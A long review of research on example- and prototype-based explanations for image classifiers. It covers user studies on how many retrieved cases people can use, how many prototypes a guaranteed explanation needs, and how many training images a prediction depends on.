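Boxes around the matching patches made people more critical of the classifier's answers. The researchers tested two methods that compare photographs patch by patch and mark five matching pairs on each neighbour. Participants using one of these methods reached 69.7% accuracy when they saw the boxes and 65.7% when they saw the same neighbours without them. However, people who saw the boxes also rejected more of the classifier's right answers than any other group. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference.

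The researchers varied the number of boxes in preliminary tests, but not the number of neighbours. Three pairs per neighbour seemed to give people too little information, while nine or more made the display too crowded. With five pairs on each of five neighbours, a person already had 25 matches to check.

Before every bird question, the researchers also showed six photographs of the predicted species, even to the group with "no explanation". Someone in the neighbour group could therefore see 11 examples in addition to the new photograph. The experiment tested the effect of adding five cases to those six, and its result might have been different for people who had no other pictures to compare.

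The display also left out every neighbour whose label differed from the classifier's prediction. Of the 20 neighbours that voted, it showed at most five, all with the winning label. If two of the 20 had that label and the rest were spread over many other species, the person saw only those two. A confidence score of 10% was then the only sign that most of the neighbours had other labels.

### Five neighbours from five classes

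Nguyen, Chen and colleagues suspected that people accept wrong answers because all the neighbours come from the predicted class. They illustrate this with a photograph of an elegant tern that a classifier labels as a Caspian tern. Five similar Caspian terns make the answer look convincing. If the display shows one neighbour from each of the five most probable species, a person may notice that another tern fits better.

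The experiment had 60 participants and showed five neighbours in both versions, so the number of cases cannot explain the 10-percentage-point difference. People who saw five species also relied less on wrong answers. Changing which cases people saw had a larger effect here than adding neighbours did in any comparison with showing no cases.

However, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues may overstate the problem with the older display. They write that people in the earlier bird study accepted wrong answers 81.5% of the time, but that figure matches the share of all answers, right or wrong, that the neighbour group accepted. The group accepted 67% of the wrong answers.

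The same neighbours also improved the classifier. A second network compared the photograph with the nearest case from each probable class and adjusted the classifier's probabilities, which raised accuracy on CUB from 85.8% to 88.6%. The researchers tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 classes, and ten worked best. The classifier therefore used ten cases while people saw five, and the researchers tuned only the classifier's number by measuring accuracy. Using two or three neighbours from each class instead of one raised accuracy only slightly, to 88.8%.

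*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) gives further evidence that the choice of cases matters. People classified images correctly 95.3% of the time when the cases were chosen with a representation trained to agree better with human judgements of similarity. Cases chosen with an ordinary classifier's representation helped less than random ones. A classifier can represent two pictures as similar for reasons that people do not see, so adding more such cases would probably not help.

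### How examples change reliance

People can ignore a classifier's advice when it is right, or follow it when their own judgement was better. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) measures these mistakes separately. People who saw examples rightly followed the AI more often than those who saw feature-based explanations. But they rightly kept to their own judgement less often than people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The wide range leaves the size of the effect uncertain, but its direction agrees with the results for birds.

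*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a better outcome from tasks without photographs, such as predicting someone's income or classifying short biographies. Examples helped people judge when to trust the AI, especially when it had misclassified both of the examples shown. People took this as a strong sign that the AI was unreliable for that kind of case. Even two examples can therefore help people spot a mistake if the display includes both the true label and the AI's prediction for each. By contrast, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen and *Visual correspondence-based explanations* showed only neighbours with the predicted label, so none of the labels shown could be evidence against the classifier's answer.

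### Predicting a decision from ten prototypes

Davoodi and colleagues instead asked people to work out what a prototype network had predicted, whether or not the prediction was right. They showed them only the ten prototypes with the highest activation.

They first removed all but these ten prototypes from the calculation and left out any photograph for which the network's prediction changed. This makes the test fairer, because people cannot be expected to predict a decision from evidence that leads to a different one. But it also limits the results to decisions that ten prototypes can reproduce, which were just 12% of decisions for ProtoPool on CUB.

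For each remaining photograph, the display listed the ten prototypes from strongest to weakest, next to the regions they matched. The strongest had a relative confidence of 100%, and the others had lower values in proportion to their activations. Each prototype's class was shown as a number, so participants could not use what they already knew about birds or cars. ProtoPool's prototypes serve many classes, so each had the numbers of its three most important classes. Participants then guessed the number of the predicted class.

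Across 607 of these displays from CUB, Stanford Cars and a seven-class part of ImageNet, people guessed correctly as follows:

| Model | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 92.9% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% |

Deformable ProtoPNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. SPARROW, another variant, is meant to give each prototype a narrower and more distinct meaning.

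The high scores show that participants could combine ten pieces of evidence into one answer, but participants may not have needed the pictures to do it. The instructions explained that the AI decides based on how similar and how frequent each class's prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes had the number 12, including the strongest, a participant could answer 12 without looking at the birds.

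This may explain why the result is so different from the experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which people used ProtoPNet's prototypes to choose between the two highest-scoring species and were right only about half the time. Their display showed prototypes for both species, so people could not pick out the answer from a list of class numbers. In experiments by Davoodi and colleagues, people judged ProtoPNet's prototypes to match the photograph only about 40% of the time. Together, the results suggest that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence much better than they can judge the evidence itself.

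ProtoPool's low score probably has more to do with classes sharing prototypes than with the number of prototypes. Its displays also had ten prototypes, but each came with three class numbers, so a person had up to 30 numbers to compare, many of them for classes the model had not predicted. Sharing prototypes makes the whole model smaller, but it made a single decision harder to follow in this display.

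### Why five is not a measured limit

The experimenters chose how many cases to show, and none compared different numbers while keeping everything else the same. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), people predicted a classifier's answers with either no neighbours or four. That design can show whether four neighbours help, but not whether two would help as much or eight would help more.

The usual choice of five comes mostly from earlier practice. *Visual correspondence-based explanations* follows previous studies that found a few images useful, and cites another study as evidence that people find ten or more hard to interpret. Yet participants in the study by Davoodi and colleagues did very well with ten prototypes when each had a class number. The number of cases people can use evidently depends on the task, since counting the labels on ten pictures is easier than searching ten birds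 for a difference in the wing.

The pilot study by Kim and colleagues came closest to varying only the number of examples, and its participants did no better with 100 pictures per species than with a few random ones. However, a study of four people is too small to establish a limit, and comparing a few pictures with 100 does not show whether five and ten would differ.

A cleaner experiment would show different groups the nearest 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 cases for the same photographs and predictions. It would measure people's accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, because an extra case can raise accuracy on one and lower it on the other. It would also record response times, which are missing from the main results of both the 2021 experiment and the bird experiment. Without them, nobody can tell whether people looked at all the cases or stopped after the first.

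The experiments with ImageNet, dogs and birds are also weak evidence about medical image retrieval, in which a doctor compares a new scan with scans from earlier patients. A radiologist may know which small region to compare and therefore inspect ten scans more easily than a lay person inspects five pictures of sparrows. But each scan might also take longer to read, so the number a radiologist can inspect could just as well be lower.

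Research on human memory does not establish how many retrieved cases a person can inspect either. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (2024) describes visual working memory as actively holding images in mind during a task. Its limited capacity would restrict the number of cases if the pictures disappeared before the person had to answer. But retrieved cases normally stay on the screen, so a person can compare the new photograph with one case, note the result, and move on to the next. Time and patience therefore probably limit the number of cases more than memory does.

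## Whether a shortened list is enough to fix the prediction

A display of three, five or ten units may not determine the prediction, because another photograph could match everything in it and still get a different prediction. An explanation is sufficient if every input that matches it gets the same prediction. The sufficient size is the number of units an explanation needs to be sufficient. For ProtoPNet on bird photographs, it averages in the hundreds.

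### What it means to match an explanation

Whether a display is sufficient depends on what the reader knows about the units it leaves out. A row of pictures alone gives no information about them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* therefore treats ProtoPNet's usual display of its k most activated prototypes as two statements:

- Each reported prototype has exactly the activation given for it.
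- Every other prototype has an activation no higher than the lowest one reported.

If these statements rule out every other class, the display is an abductive latent explanation. "Abductive" here means that the conditions are sufficient for the result, and "latent" refers to the network's internal vectors. The guarantee covers every possible input.

One prediction can have several sufficient explanations of different lengths. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* gives an example in which the units are components of the input vector, not neighbours. For the input (0, 0, 0), a classifier that uses one neighbour always gives the same answer if the first two components stay at 0, or if only the third stays at 0. Both components are needed in the first explanation, but it is twice as long as the second. Researchers call both explanations minimal, so a "minimal" explanation is not necessarily the shortest.

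### A penguin classifier with five prototypes

The paper that defines these explanations for ProtoPNet illustrates them with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. For one photograph, the activations and weights are as follows.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
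| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor penguin scores 10 + 30 + 7 = 47, and the royal penguin scores 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network predicts a royal penguin. A display limited to the top prototype would give only the royal's beak, with an activation of 8, as the reason for this prediction.

A second photograph has activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, in the same order. Its top prototype is again the royal's beak at 8, so the photograph matches the explanation. But the emperor penguin scores 137 and the royal penguin 115, so the prediction changes, which shows that the single prototype was not sufficient to fix it.

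Reporting the top two prototypes is enough to fix the prediction. The royal's beak is at 8 and the emperor's neck patch is at 3, so none of the other three can be above 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back are both at 3 and the royal's crests are at 0. The emperor then scores 30 + 30 + 21 = 81 and the royal scores 15 + 80 + 0 = 95. The royal's score is still 14 higher, so every photograph that matches the two-prototype explanation gets the same prediction.

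The second prototype in this explanation is evidence for the wrong penguin, but it belongs in the list because its low activation limits the activations of all the prototypes below it. Without that limit, the unreported activations could rise to about 9.2, the maximum of ProtoPNet's similarity formula with its usual constant, and the emperor could win by 60 points. Showing two prototypes is therefore not a sufficient explanation unless the designer also tells the reader that they are the two strongest.

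### Adding prototypes until no other class can win

For a network with many classes, the top-k algorithm repeats this calculation for every rival:

1. Sort the prototypes by activation and start with an empty list.
2. Add the most activated prototype that is not yet on the list.
3. For each rival class, imagine the worst case. Every unlisted prototype that favours the rival over the predicted class gets the lowest activation on the list, and every other unlisted prototype gets 0.
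4. Rule out each rival that cannot win even then.
5. Stop when no rivals remain, and otherwise return to step 2.

Because the order is fixed, the result is the shortest sufficient list of this kind. The algorithm needs only additions and comparisons. Earlier methods for guaranteed explanations used a general-purpose solver to search for counterexamples among individual pixels, which is too slow for large networks.

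A simplified bird classifier shows why the list can become long. Suppose each species has ten prototypes, with a weight of 1 for their own species and 0 for all others. If the ten most activated prototypes all belong to the predicted species, the list can stop there, because no rival can have ten better matches. But suppose only five of the predicted species' prototypes match the photograph well, at 4.0 each, and the other five hardly match. The listed prototypes then give the predicted species 20 points. A rival with no prototypes on the list could have all ten at the lowest listed activation, so the list must continue until that activation is at most 2.0. It will then include every prototype of any species with an activation above 2.0, which could be hundreds if many species have similar wings and heads.

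### Limits from the distances between prototypes

The top-k method applies one limit to all unlisted prototypes. A second method uses the prototypes' fixed positions in the latent representation to give each unlisted prototype its own limits. If a patch is at distance d from prototype A, and A is at distance D from prototype B, then the patch's distance from B must be between |D − d| and D + d.

If a patch is 0.1 away from a cardinal's head and the head is 1.0 away from a sparrow's wing, the patch is between 0.9 and 1.1 away from the wing. Its similarity to the wing is then between 0.60 and 0.80 under ProtoPNet's formula. Distances to several prototypes narrow the possibilities further, because the patch must lie where the spheres around those prototypes meet.

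Each such distance describes only one patch, and ProtoPNet usually divides a photograph into 49 patches, so the explanation consists of patch-prototype pairs. This method shortened the explanations for images that the network treated as a single patch. For CIFAR-10, it needed an average of 8.7 pairs, compared with 41.4 prototypes for the top-k method. On CUB, it needed 671 pairs for correct predictions and all 98,000 possible pairs for incorrect ones. The version with spheres did not finish on CUB within two days.

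### How many prototypes a guarantee takes

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* reports the top-k results for one ProtoPNet per dataset, and each network started with ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Prototypes needed, all predictions | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
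| Stanford Cars | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Pets | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Flowers | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The 239 prototypes for an average bird are 12% of the model's 2,000, and looking at each for ten seconds would take about 40 minutes. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, guaranteeing the prediction requires about 90% of the model's prototypes.

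The paper concludes that nearly all of these models' usual explanations are misleading, because the average is above ten on every dataset except MNIST. An average above ten doesn't prove this, since a few very long lists could raise it even if ten prototypes were enough for most photographs. That could be the case for correctly classified cars, where the average is 12.3. The conclusion is much more plausible for CUB, where the average is above 200, but verifying it would require knowing the share of photographs for which ten prototypes are enough.

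Wrong predictions need longer lists than correct ones, especially for cars, where the average list is 11 times as long. This is probably because the winning class leads by less when the network is wrong, so the algorithm has to rule out more possibilities. The researchers suggest using list length as a sign of uncertainty. That could work, but the difference between the two highest scores might be just as good a sign, and the network already computes both scores.

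### Five networks compared on birds

In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues applied the top-k method to other prototype networks trained on CUB. One of them, the Gaussian network, represents each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution instead of a point. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed, with the spread across photographs after the ± sign.

| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Share of the model's prototypes |
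|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | about 16% |
| Gaussian | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 30.5% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2.3% |

ProtoPNet needs 17 times as many prototypes as PIP-Net, although their accuracies are only 1.2 points apart. A sufficient explanation can therefore be fairly short without much loss of accuracy. TesNet is the most accurate of the five and has the second-shortest explanations.

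The number of prototypes needed varies widely between photographs. For TesNet, the spread is almost three times the average. Since no list can be shorter than one prototype, a minority of photographs with hundreds of prototypes must be raising the average, and a typical photograph probably needs far fewer than 58. The average also varies between trained models. The two ProtoPNets in the 2025 and 2026 papers have about the same accuracy on birds, but one needs 239 prototypes on average and the other 314.

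Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short lists to its last layer, in which most weights are zero and none are negative. PIP-Net's activations probably help too, because only about ten prototypes respond to a typical bird. Once the list includes those, the limit for all the others is close to zero. In ProtoPNet, even poor matches keep a noticeable activation, so the limit falls slowly.

This advantage does not hold on every dataset. On pets, PIP-Net needed 131 prototypes with the top-k method, but only 30 with a method designed for PIP-Net's sparse weights. That method first lists every prototype that counts towards the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly. It then assumes that all unlisted prototypes have the maximum activation of 1, and adds prototypes to the list until no other class could score higher. On birds, it needed 28% of PIP-Net's prototypes, or about 216,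 compared with 18 for top-k. The list probably has to include at least one prototype for most of the 199 other species to keep their scores down.

No network in Soria and colleagues' comparison has reliably short explanations. They describe PIP-Net as having the smallest explanations on all three of their datasets, but they also report that TesNet needed only 4.4% of its prototypes on pets, or about 16 if it has ten per breed. On flowers, TesNet needed 295 prototypes with the same method, more than ProtoPNet's 199.

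They also caution that pruning or merging prototypes, which they did not do before the comparison, would have reduced the counts. A pruned ProtoPNet might therefore compare better with PIP-Net. For this reason, they consider the share of the model's prototypes a fairer measure than the number. But a reader has to look at each prototype, and the 67 from ProtoPool take less time than the 95 from the Gaussian network, although the 67 are a much larger share of their model. A designer could also lower the share by adding prototypes that never respond to anything.

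### Combinations that real photographs may never produce

The top-k method lets each unreported activation take any value up to the limit, regardless of the others, but real activations are not independent. In the penguin example, the photograph that changes the prediction has strong matches for an emperor's beak, an emperor's neck patch and a royal's beak. A photograph of one bird is unlikely to match all three, but a photograph of two penguins could.

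Excluding impossible combinations can shorten the explanation. Suppose that when the royal's beak is at 8, the activations of the emperor's beak and neck patch add up to at most 6. Even with the black back at 8 and the crests at 0, the emperor's score minus the royal's would be at most 60 + 16 − 80 = −4. The royal's beak alone would then be sufficient.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) proves a general version of this for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. Taking known constraints on the inputs into account never makes the best sufficient explanations longer, and it can make them shorter. The 239 prototypes for CUB are therefore an upper estimate of the number that real bird photographs require. Nobody has measured how much lower the true number is, which would require knowing which combinations of activations are possible.

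How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. For ordinary bird photographs, a combination that never occurs is no reason to lengthen the list. For a safety check, unusual inputs may be the ones that matter, and someone who wants to fool the classifier could try to create a picture with the dangerous combination.

### A guarantee and the main reasons

Many readers want to know the main reasons for a prediction, but a sufficient explanation can leave some of them out. In the penguin example, the royal penguin gets 80 of its 115 points from its beak and 30 from its crests. The shortest sufficient list contains the beak and the emperor's neck patch, which is a reason against the prediction, but omits the crests, the second most important reason for it.

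A less demanding test sets the unreported activations to zero and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Davoodi and colleagues used a test of this kind to choose photographs for their experiment. The royal's beak alone passes, with 80 points against 0. But the unreported prototypes could have activations other than zero, so the test shows that the beak can produce the prediction by itself, not that it outweighs whatever else may be in the picture.

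A test between these two could measure how often the prediction stays the same among realistic inputs that match the explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies probabilistic versions of sufficient reasons, which relax the strict guarantee in this way. A designer could use a large set of bird photographs to find how many prototypes an explanation needs for the prediction to stay the same 95% of the time. Since two photographs almost never have exactly equal activations, the designer would also have to decide how close counts as a match. The result would depend on the photographs chosen, but it would probably be much more useful to a reader than a list of 239 prototypes.

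### When one prototype is enough

ProtoSolo's score for a species is its highest similarity times a single weight, if we ignore the tiny weights between different species. One prototype could therefore in principle determine the prediction.

Suppose all species have the same weight, and the display shows the prototype with the highest similarity in the whole model, g. No other species can have a similarity above g, so none can have a higher score. If the reader knows that this prototype is the best match in the model, it is enough to fix the prediction unless there is an exact tie.

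With unequal weights, this no longer holds. In the albatross example from Peng and colleagues, the Laysan albatross scores 15.89 points with a weight of about 3.18, and the western gull's weight is about 2.66. A gull prototype's similarity could be at most 4.99, for a score of 13.3, so the single albatross prototype is enough to rule out the gull. But a species with a weight of 3.5 could score up to 17.5 and outscore the albatross.

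To rule out such a species, the explanation must continue until the lowest listed similarity, t, satisfies

t < g × (weight of the predicted species / highest weight of any species)

Here, t must be below 4.99 × 3.18 / 3.5, or about 4.5. If the next-best prototype has a similarity of 4.2, two prototypes are enough. If 30 prototypes of albatrosses and gulls have similarities between 4.5 and 4.99, the list has to include all of them.

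Peng and colleagues report that every species' weight is above 1, but not how much the weights differ, so the sufficient size for their model is unknown. Giving all species the same fixed weight would make the explanation sufficient by design, but it might lower accuracy.

### When the displayed neighbours decide the vote

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Suppose k neighbours have equal votes and the display shows s of them, all from the winning class. In the worst case, the other k − s all vote for the same rival. The displayed neighbours fix the prediction only if

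s > k − s

so they must be more than half of the voters. Five displayed neighbours are enough for any k up to 9. With ten voters, the other five could produce a tie. A classifier with 20 voters needs 11 displayed neighbours from the winning class, and one with 75 needs 38.

Nine votes were also among the most accurate choices on ImageNet. If at least five of the nine neighbours agree, showing five that agree is enough to fix the prediction. If the winning class has only four votes and the other five are split between several classes, the display must also include enough of those five to rule out another class reaching four votes. In general, the winning class's lead among the displayed neighbours must be larger than the number of hidden neighbours.

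When the display shows the nearest neighbours, giving nearer neighbours more weight can help the shortened list determine the prediction. With the rank weights that Geirhos and colleagues preferred, the five nearest hold more than half of the total weight for any k up to 26, so they determine the prediction if they all have the same label. At k = 50, the 45 hidden neighbours could outvote them.

A designer could also fix the prediction without showing any pictures, by writing "11 of 20 neighbours are house sparrows". But that count doesn't help a reader judge whether the neighbours resemble the new photograph. Showing pictures of five of the 20 neighbours alongside the full vote count would fix the prediction and also let the reader compare them with the new photograph.

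### How many training cases a prediction depends on

The guarantees so far apply to a fixed trained model as the input varies. Researchers have also fixed the input and asked how many training cases they would have to remove for a model trained on the rest to make a different prediction. The set of removed cases is closer to what *Unifying Formal Explanations* calls a contrastive reason, which is a set of features whose alteration changes the prediction.

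The number of neighbours needed to fix a prediction can be much smaller than the number that must be deleted to change it. Suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier gives five neighbours equal votes. The 200 stored photographs nearest to a new bird are all house sparrows, and the next three are song sparrows. Three displayed neighbours are enough to fix the vote, but if someone deletes those three from the store, the next house sparrows take their places and the prediction stays the same. Changing it would require deleting 198 house sparrows, so that only two remain among the five nearest.

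For ordinary neural networks, the number of training examples that must be removed to change a prediction is also often much larger than a display could hold. *Datamodels* (2022) estimated this number for 300 test images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The researchers trained many networks on random parts of the training set and fitted a formula that predicts how each training image affects the prediction for a given test image. They then removed the images with the largest predicted effect and retrained the network. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer training images caused a misclassification, and for a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the estimated sets for over 90% of the test images.

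These numbers are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set. They also depend heavily on how the training images are chosen. When the researchers used other methods, including closeness in a network's representation, they had to remove more than 600 images per test image to change a fifth of the predictions.

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, got better results from selecting the closest training images by using a different representation. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they used a network trained without labels to find the training images of the same class that looked most like it. Removing fewer than 500 of these changed the prediction for 23% of the test images, and removing up to 1,280 changed it for 55%. On ImageNet, where they tested only 30 photographs, removing fewer than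 16 training images changed the prediction for four photographs, and removing fewer than 130 changed it for 16.

Similar-looking training images therefore influence a network's predictions, which supports showing them to people. But five neighbours are usually a small part of the training data that a prediction depends on. The representation also matters. Singla and colleagues found smaller sets with features learned without labels than with features from an ordinary classifier, which many retrieval displays use.

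Text classifiers give similar numbers. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied simple linear models on five two-class tasks, such as distinguishing positive from negative film reviews. They estimated the effect of removing each training text without retraining, then collected the most influential texts until they estimated that removing the set would change the prediction. Where they found such a set, it contained between 134 and 569 texts on average, depending on the task and the type of model. They found one for 99% of tweets with one model, but for only 9% of essays with another. One model had a set for 90% of tweets, but the prediction changed after retraining for only 68%.

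Removing a single training case is sometimes enough to change a prediction. One model wrongly classified a favourable film review as negative, and removing one training review would have corrected the error. The two reviews had little in common beyond mentioning sex and drugs. Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could use such cases to contest a decision, for instance by arguing that the training example is irrelevant. They also point out that several different sets of examples may each change the same prediction if removed, so the set they find may not be the only one.

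Changing labels has a stronger effect than removing cases, because a mislabelled image trains the network towards the wrong answer. In *Datamodels*, mislabelling 35 images was enough to change half of the CIFAR-10 predictions, while removing images took 250. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) found in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that relabelling less than 2% of the training data could always change a prediction in the simple two-class models they tested.

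The best way to find influential cases seems to depend on the kind of influence. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) repeated the removal test on CIFAR-10, and removing the images chosen by its own methods changed more predictions than removing those closest in the classifier's representation. It also tested images with a hidden trigger, a small black-and-white pattern in one corner that the network had learned to associate with a wrong label. For these, the 50 closest training images included 98.5% of the relevant ones that a list of that length could contain, while some methods designed to measure influence found about 1%. A retrieved case can therefore show why a network made a particular mistake even when removing a few such cases would not change most of its predictions.

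## Whether a small set of prototypes hides what the model responds to

If a model is small enough, an explanation can list every prototype it uses, so nobody has to ask whether a partial list fixes the prediction. But a complete list can still mislead if a prototype responds to several things and its picture shows only one. The argument that small models have this problem runs as follows:

1. The task requires the model to recognise several distinct patterns.
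2. The model has fewer prototypes than there are patterns.
3. Therefore, either some prototype responds to more than one pattern, or the model misses a pattern.
4. People assume that each prototype stands for a single pattern.
5. Therefore, people who see a mixed prototype misunderstand what the model responds to.

### Sun and dog in one prototype

The clip-art example in *PIP Net* satisfies the first two steps by design. The children are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise, so the network has two patterns to recognise. If it is limited to one prototype for the happy scenes, it has to combine the two patterns or miss one.

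One prototype can easily cover both suns and dogs because training adjusts the network that turns patches into vectors as well as the prototypes. ProtoPNet's cluster cost is low when every happy scene has a patch close to the prototype, and its separation cost is low when no sad scene does. If the network gives suns and dogs almost the same vector, one prototype at that point keeps both costs low. Adding a second prototype doesn't guarantee that suns and dogs will be separated, because both prototypes could end up at the same point without raising either cost.

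A prototype that mixes two patterns may not lower accuracy the way a missed pattern usually does. Suppose that out of 100 happy scenes, 40 contain only a sun, 40 contain only a dog and 20 contain both. A prototype for suns alone would miss 40 scenes, while a mixed one that responds to either a sun or a dog would miss none. If a small model keeps its accuracy, either the extra prototypes were unnecessary or some of its prototypes are mixed, and we can't tell which from its accuracy.

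*PIP Net* presents the example as something existing networks could learn, especially when trained to have few prototypes, but does not report how often they do.

### Whether the model is short of prototypes

Nobody knows how many patterns a model needs to tell 200 bird species apart. In principle, eight well-chosen yes-or-no features are enough, so a classifier doesn't need all of CUB's 312 attributes, which outnumber ProtoPool's 202 prototypes.

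Many of the prototypes in a large model are also duplicates. When Rymarczyk and colleagues merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species, all eighteen showed a belly brighter than the wings. If that description is right, the merge removed seventeen duplicates without removing any pattern. The surviving prototype kept its vector, and only the last layer changed, so it responds to the same patches as before. Merging of this kind therefore cannot turn a clear prototype into a mixed one.

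Whether two prototypes are duplicates depends partly on who is judging. Rymarczyk and colleagues count some pairs of prototypes as similar in meaning even though their colours are distributed differently. A birdwatcher who relies on colour might consider them two different patterns.

The clearest sign of a real shortage of prototypes comes from object detection, in which a model has to find and label every object in a picture. In *ProtoP-OD*, Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues (2024) trained one detector with 300 prototypes and another with 150. The smaller detector had one or two prototypes for each kind of object, except people, which had four. Its detection score was 37.8, against 38.0 for the larger one, a difference within the variation between runs.

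With 150, though, the prototypes themselves tended to respond to several kinds of content and to cover larger, coarser areas. One prototype for people responded to both human torsos and image backgrounds. Another detector, with 300 prototypes and a larger underlying network, had separate prototypes for bodies, heads, ties and the space between people.

This result matches the argument's prediction, and accuracy changed too little to reveal it. But Rath-Manakidis and colleagues judged the prototypes by looking at them and did not count how many were mixed. They also found that the smaller model's prototype maps were easier to read, because fewer prototypes appeared in each picture. Their design sometimes produced redundant or unused prototypes, so having more prototypes did not mean that each one was useful.

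For birds, the closest evidence comes from QPM, whose 50 shared features contain an average of 2.58 concepts each.

### Seven prototypes for seven classes

While preparing their experiments, Davoodi and colleagues also noticed that the prototypes in their seven-prototype TesNet looked very little like the regions they matched in new photographs. The model reached about 88% accuracy and had one prototype each for big cats, wild cats, domestic cats, foxes, wolves, collies and Swiss mountain dogs.

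This can happen because the model is discriminative, so it only has to rank the right class above the others. Suppose all the weights are equal and a photograph of a fox has a similarity of 0.20 to the fox prototype and at most 0.15 to any other. The model predicts a fox. Similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 would give the same prediction with the same lead. A person who sees the fox prototype next to the matching region expects them to look alike, but the model can predict a fox even when they match poorly, as long as the other six prototypes match worse.

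Using few prototypes probably makes poor matches more common, since a single prototype for all big cats has to represent both lions and tigers, seen from the front and from the side.

A mixed prototype, such as the sun-and-dog one, responds strongly to two things, whereas a poorly matched prototype, such as the fox in this example, responds weakly to whatever is in the photograph. In both cases, the reader can learn little from the prototype's picture about what the model responded to.

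Davoodi and colleagues do not quantify how dissimilar the regions were or compare the seven-prototype model with a larger version of it. They say only that having few prototypes may reduce similarity. Matches were also poor in their main experiments, where most of the models had ten prototypes per class, so a shortage of prototypes cannot be the only cause.

### How people read a prototype

In those main experiments, people judged prototypes and matches separately. They rated 95% of TesNet's prototypes acceptable, meaning that the marked region showed a relevant and identifiable part of the subject. But they judged that only 43% of its matches showed the same concept as the prototype. For ProtoTree, the figures were 90% and 35%.

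ProtoTree's result is striking because its purity on birds is only 0.13, so the patches that best match one of its prototypes rarely show the same body part. A single patch can evidently look clear even when its prototype is unclear. However, the two results come from separately trained models, and the judgements also covered cars and mammals.

This supports the assumption that people read a prototype as one pattern, at least when they see one picture of it. The assumption is weaker when they see ten patches per prototype, because a reader who sees five heads and five wings can tell that something is wrong. Showing more patches therefore partly fixes the problem without changing the model.

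These experiments did not include the most direct test of whether mixed prototypes mislead people, which would be to have them describe a prototype in words and then check the description against the model's responses.

### Measuring whether a prototype means one thing

Because body parts are marked in CUB, researchers can check automatically whether a prototype consistently matches the same part. *PIP Net* calls this purity and measures it using a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each of the ten photographs that match a prototype best. If seven of the ten patches contain the centre of the beak, and no other part appears more often, the purity is 0.7.

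Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) use a stricter test in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*. They take every test photograph of the prototype's species and draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the best match. If at least 80% of the boxes contain the same part, the prototype is consistent. The model's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that pass. One prototype of the yellow-billed cuckoo passed because it marked the head in 97% of photographs, while another failed because its best match varied between the wing, belly and feet.

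The table shows purity on the training photographs and the range of consistency scores over five underlying networks.

| Model | Prototypes | Purity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 0.44 | 15–32% |
| TesNet | 2,000 | – | 47–63% |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 731 | 0.63 | – |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 0.92 | – |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 0.43 | – |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 0.35 | 32–49% |
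| ProtoTree | 202 | 0.13 | 10–22% |

*PIP Net* points out that among the four older models with a purity score, smaller explanations go with lower purity. That fits the argument, but four models are a small sample, and they differ in much more than explanation size. ProtoPool and ProtoTree have the same number of prototypes, yet ProtoPool's purity is almost three times as high. ProtoPShare has a fifth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and about the same purity, as one would expect if merging leaves the surviving prototypes unchanged.

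PIP-Net doesn't fit the pattern, since both versions are purer than ProtoPNet with far fewer prototypes. Of the two, the version with more prototypes is less pure. *PIP Net* suggests, as one explanation, that ResNet-50 starts with too many candidates (2,048, against 768 for ConvNeXt-Tiny).

Models with more prototypes did not score higher on consistency either. ProtoPool scored higher than ProtoPNet with all five networks, despite having a tenth as many prototypes. Schlinge and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, from about 200 prototypes to 2,000, although PIP-Net scored slightly higher than the others. They conclude that a prototype may show one coherent concept in a single photograph but typically stands for several across the test set.

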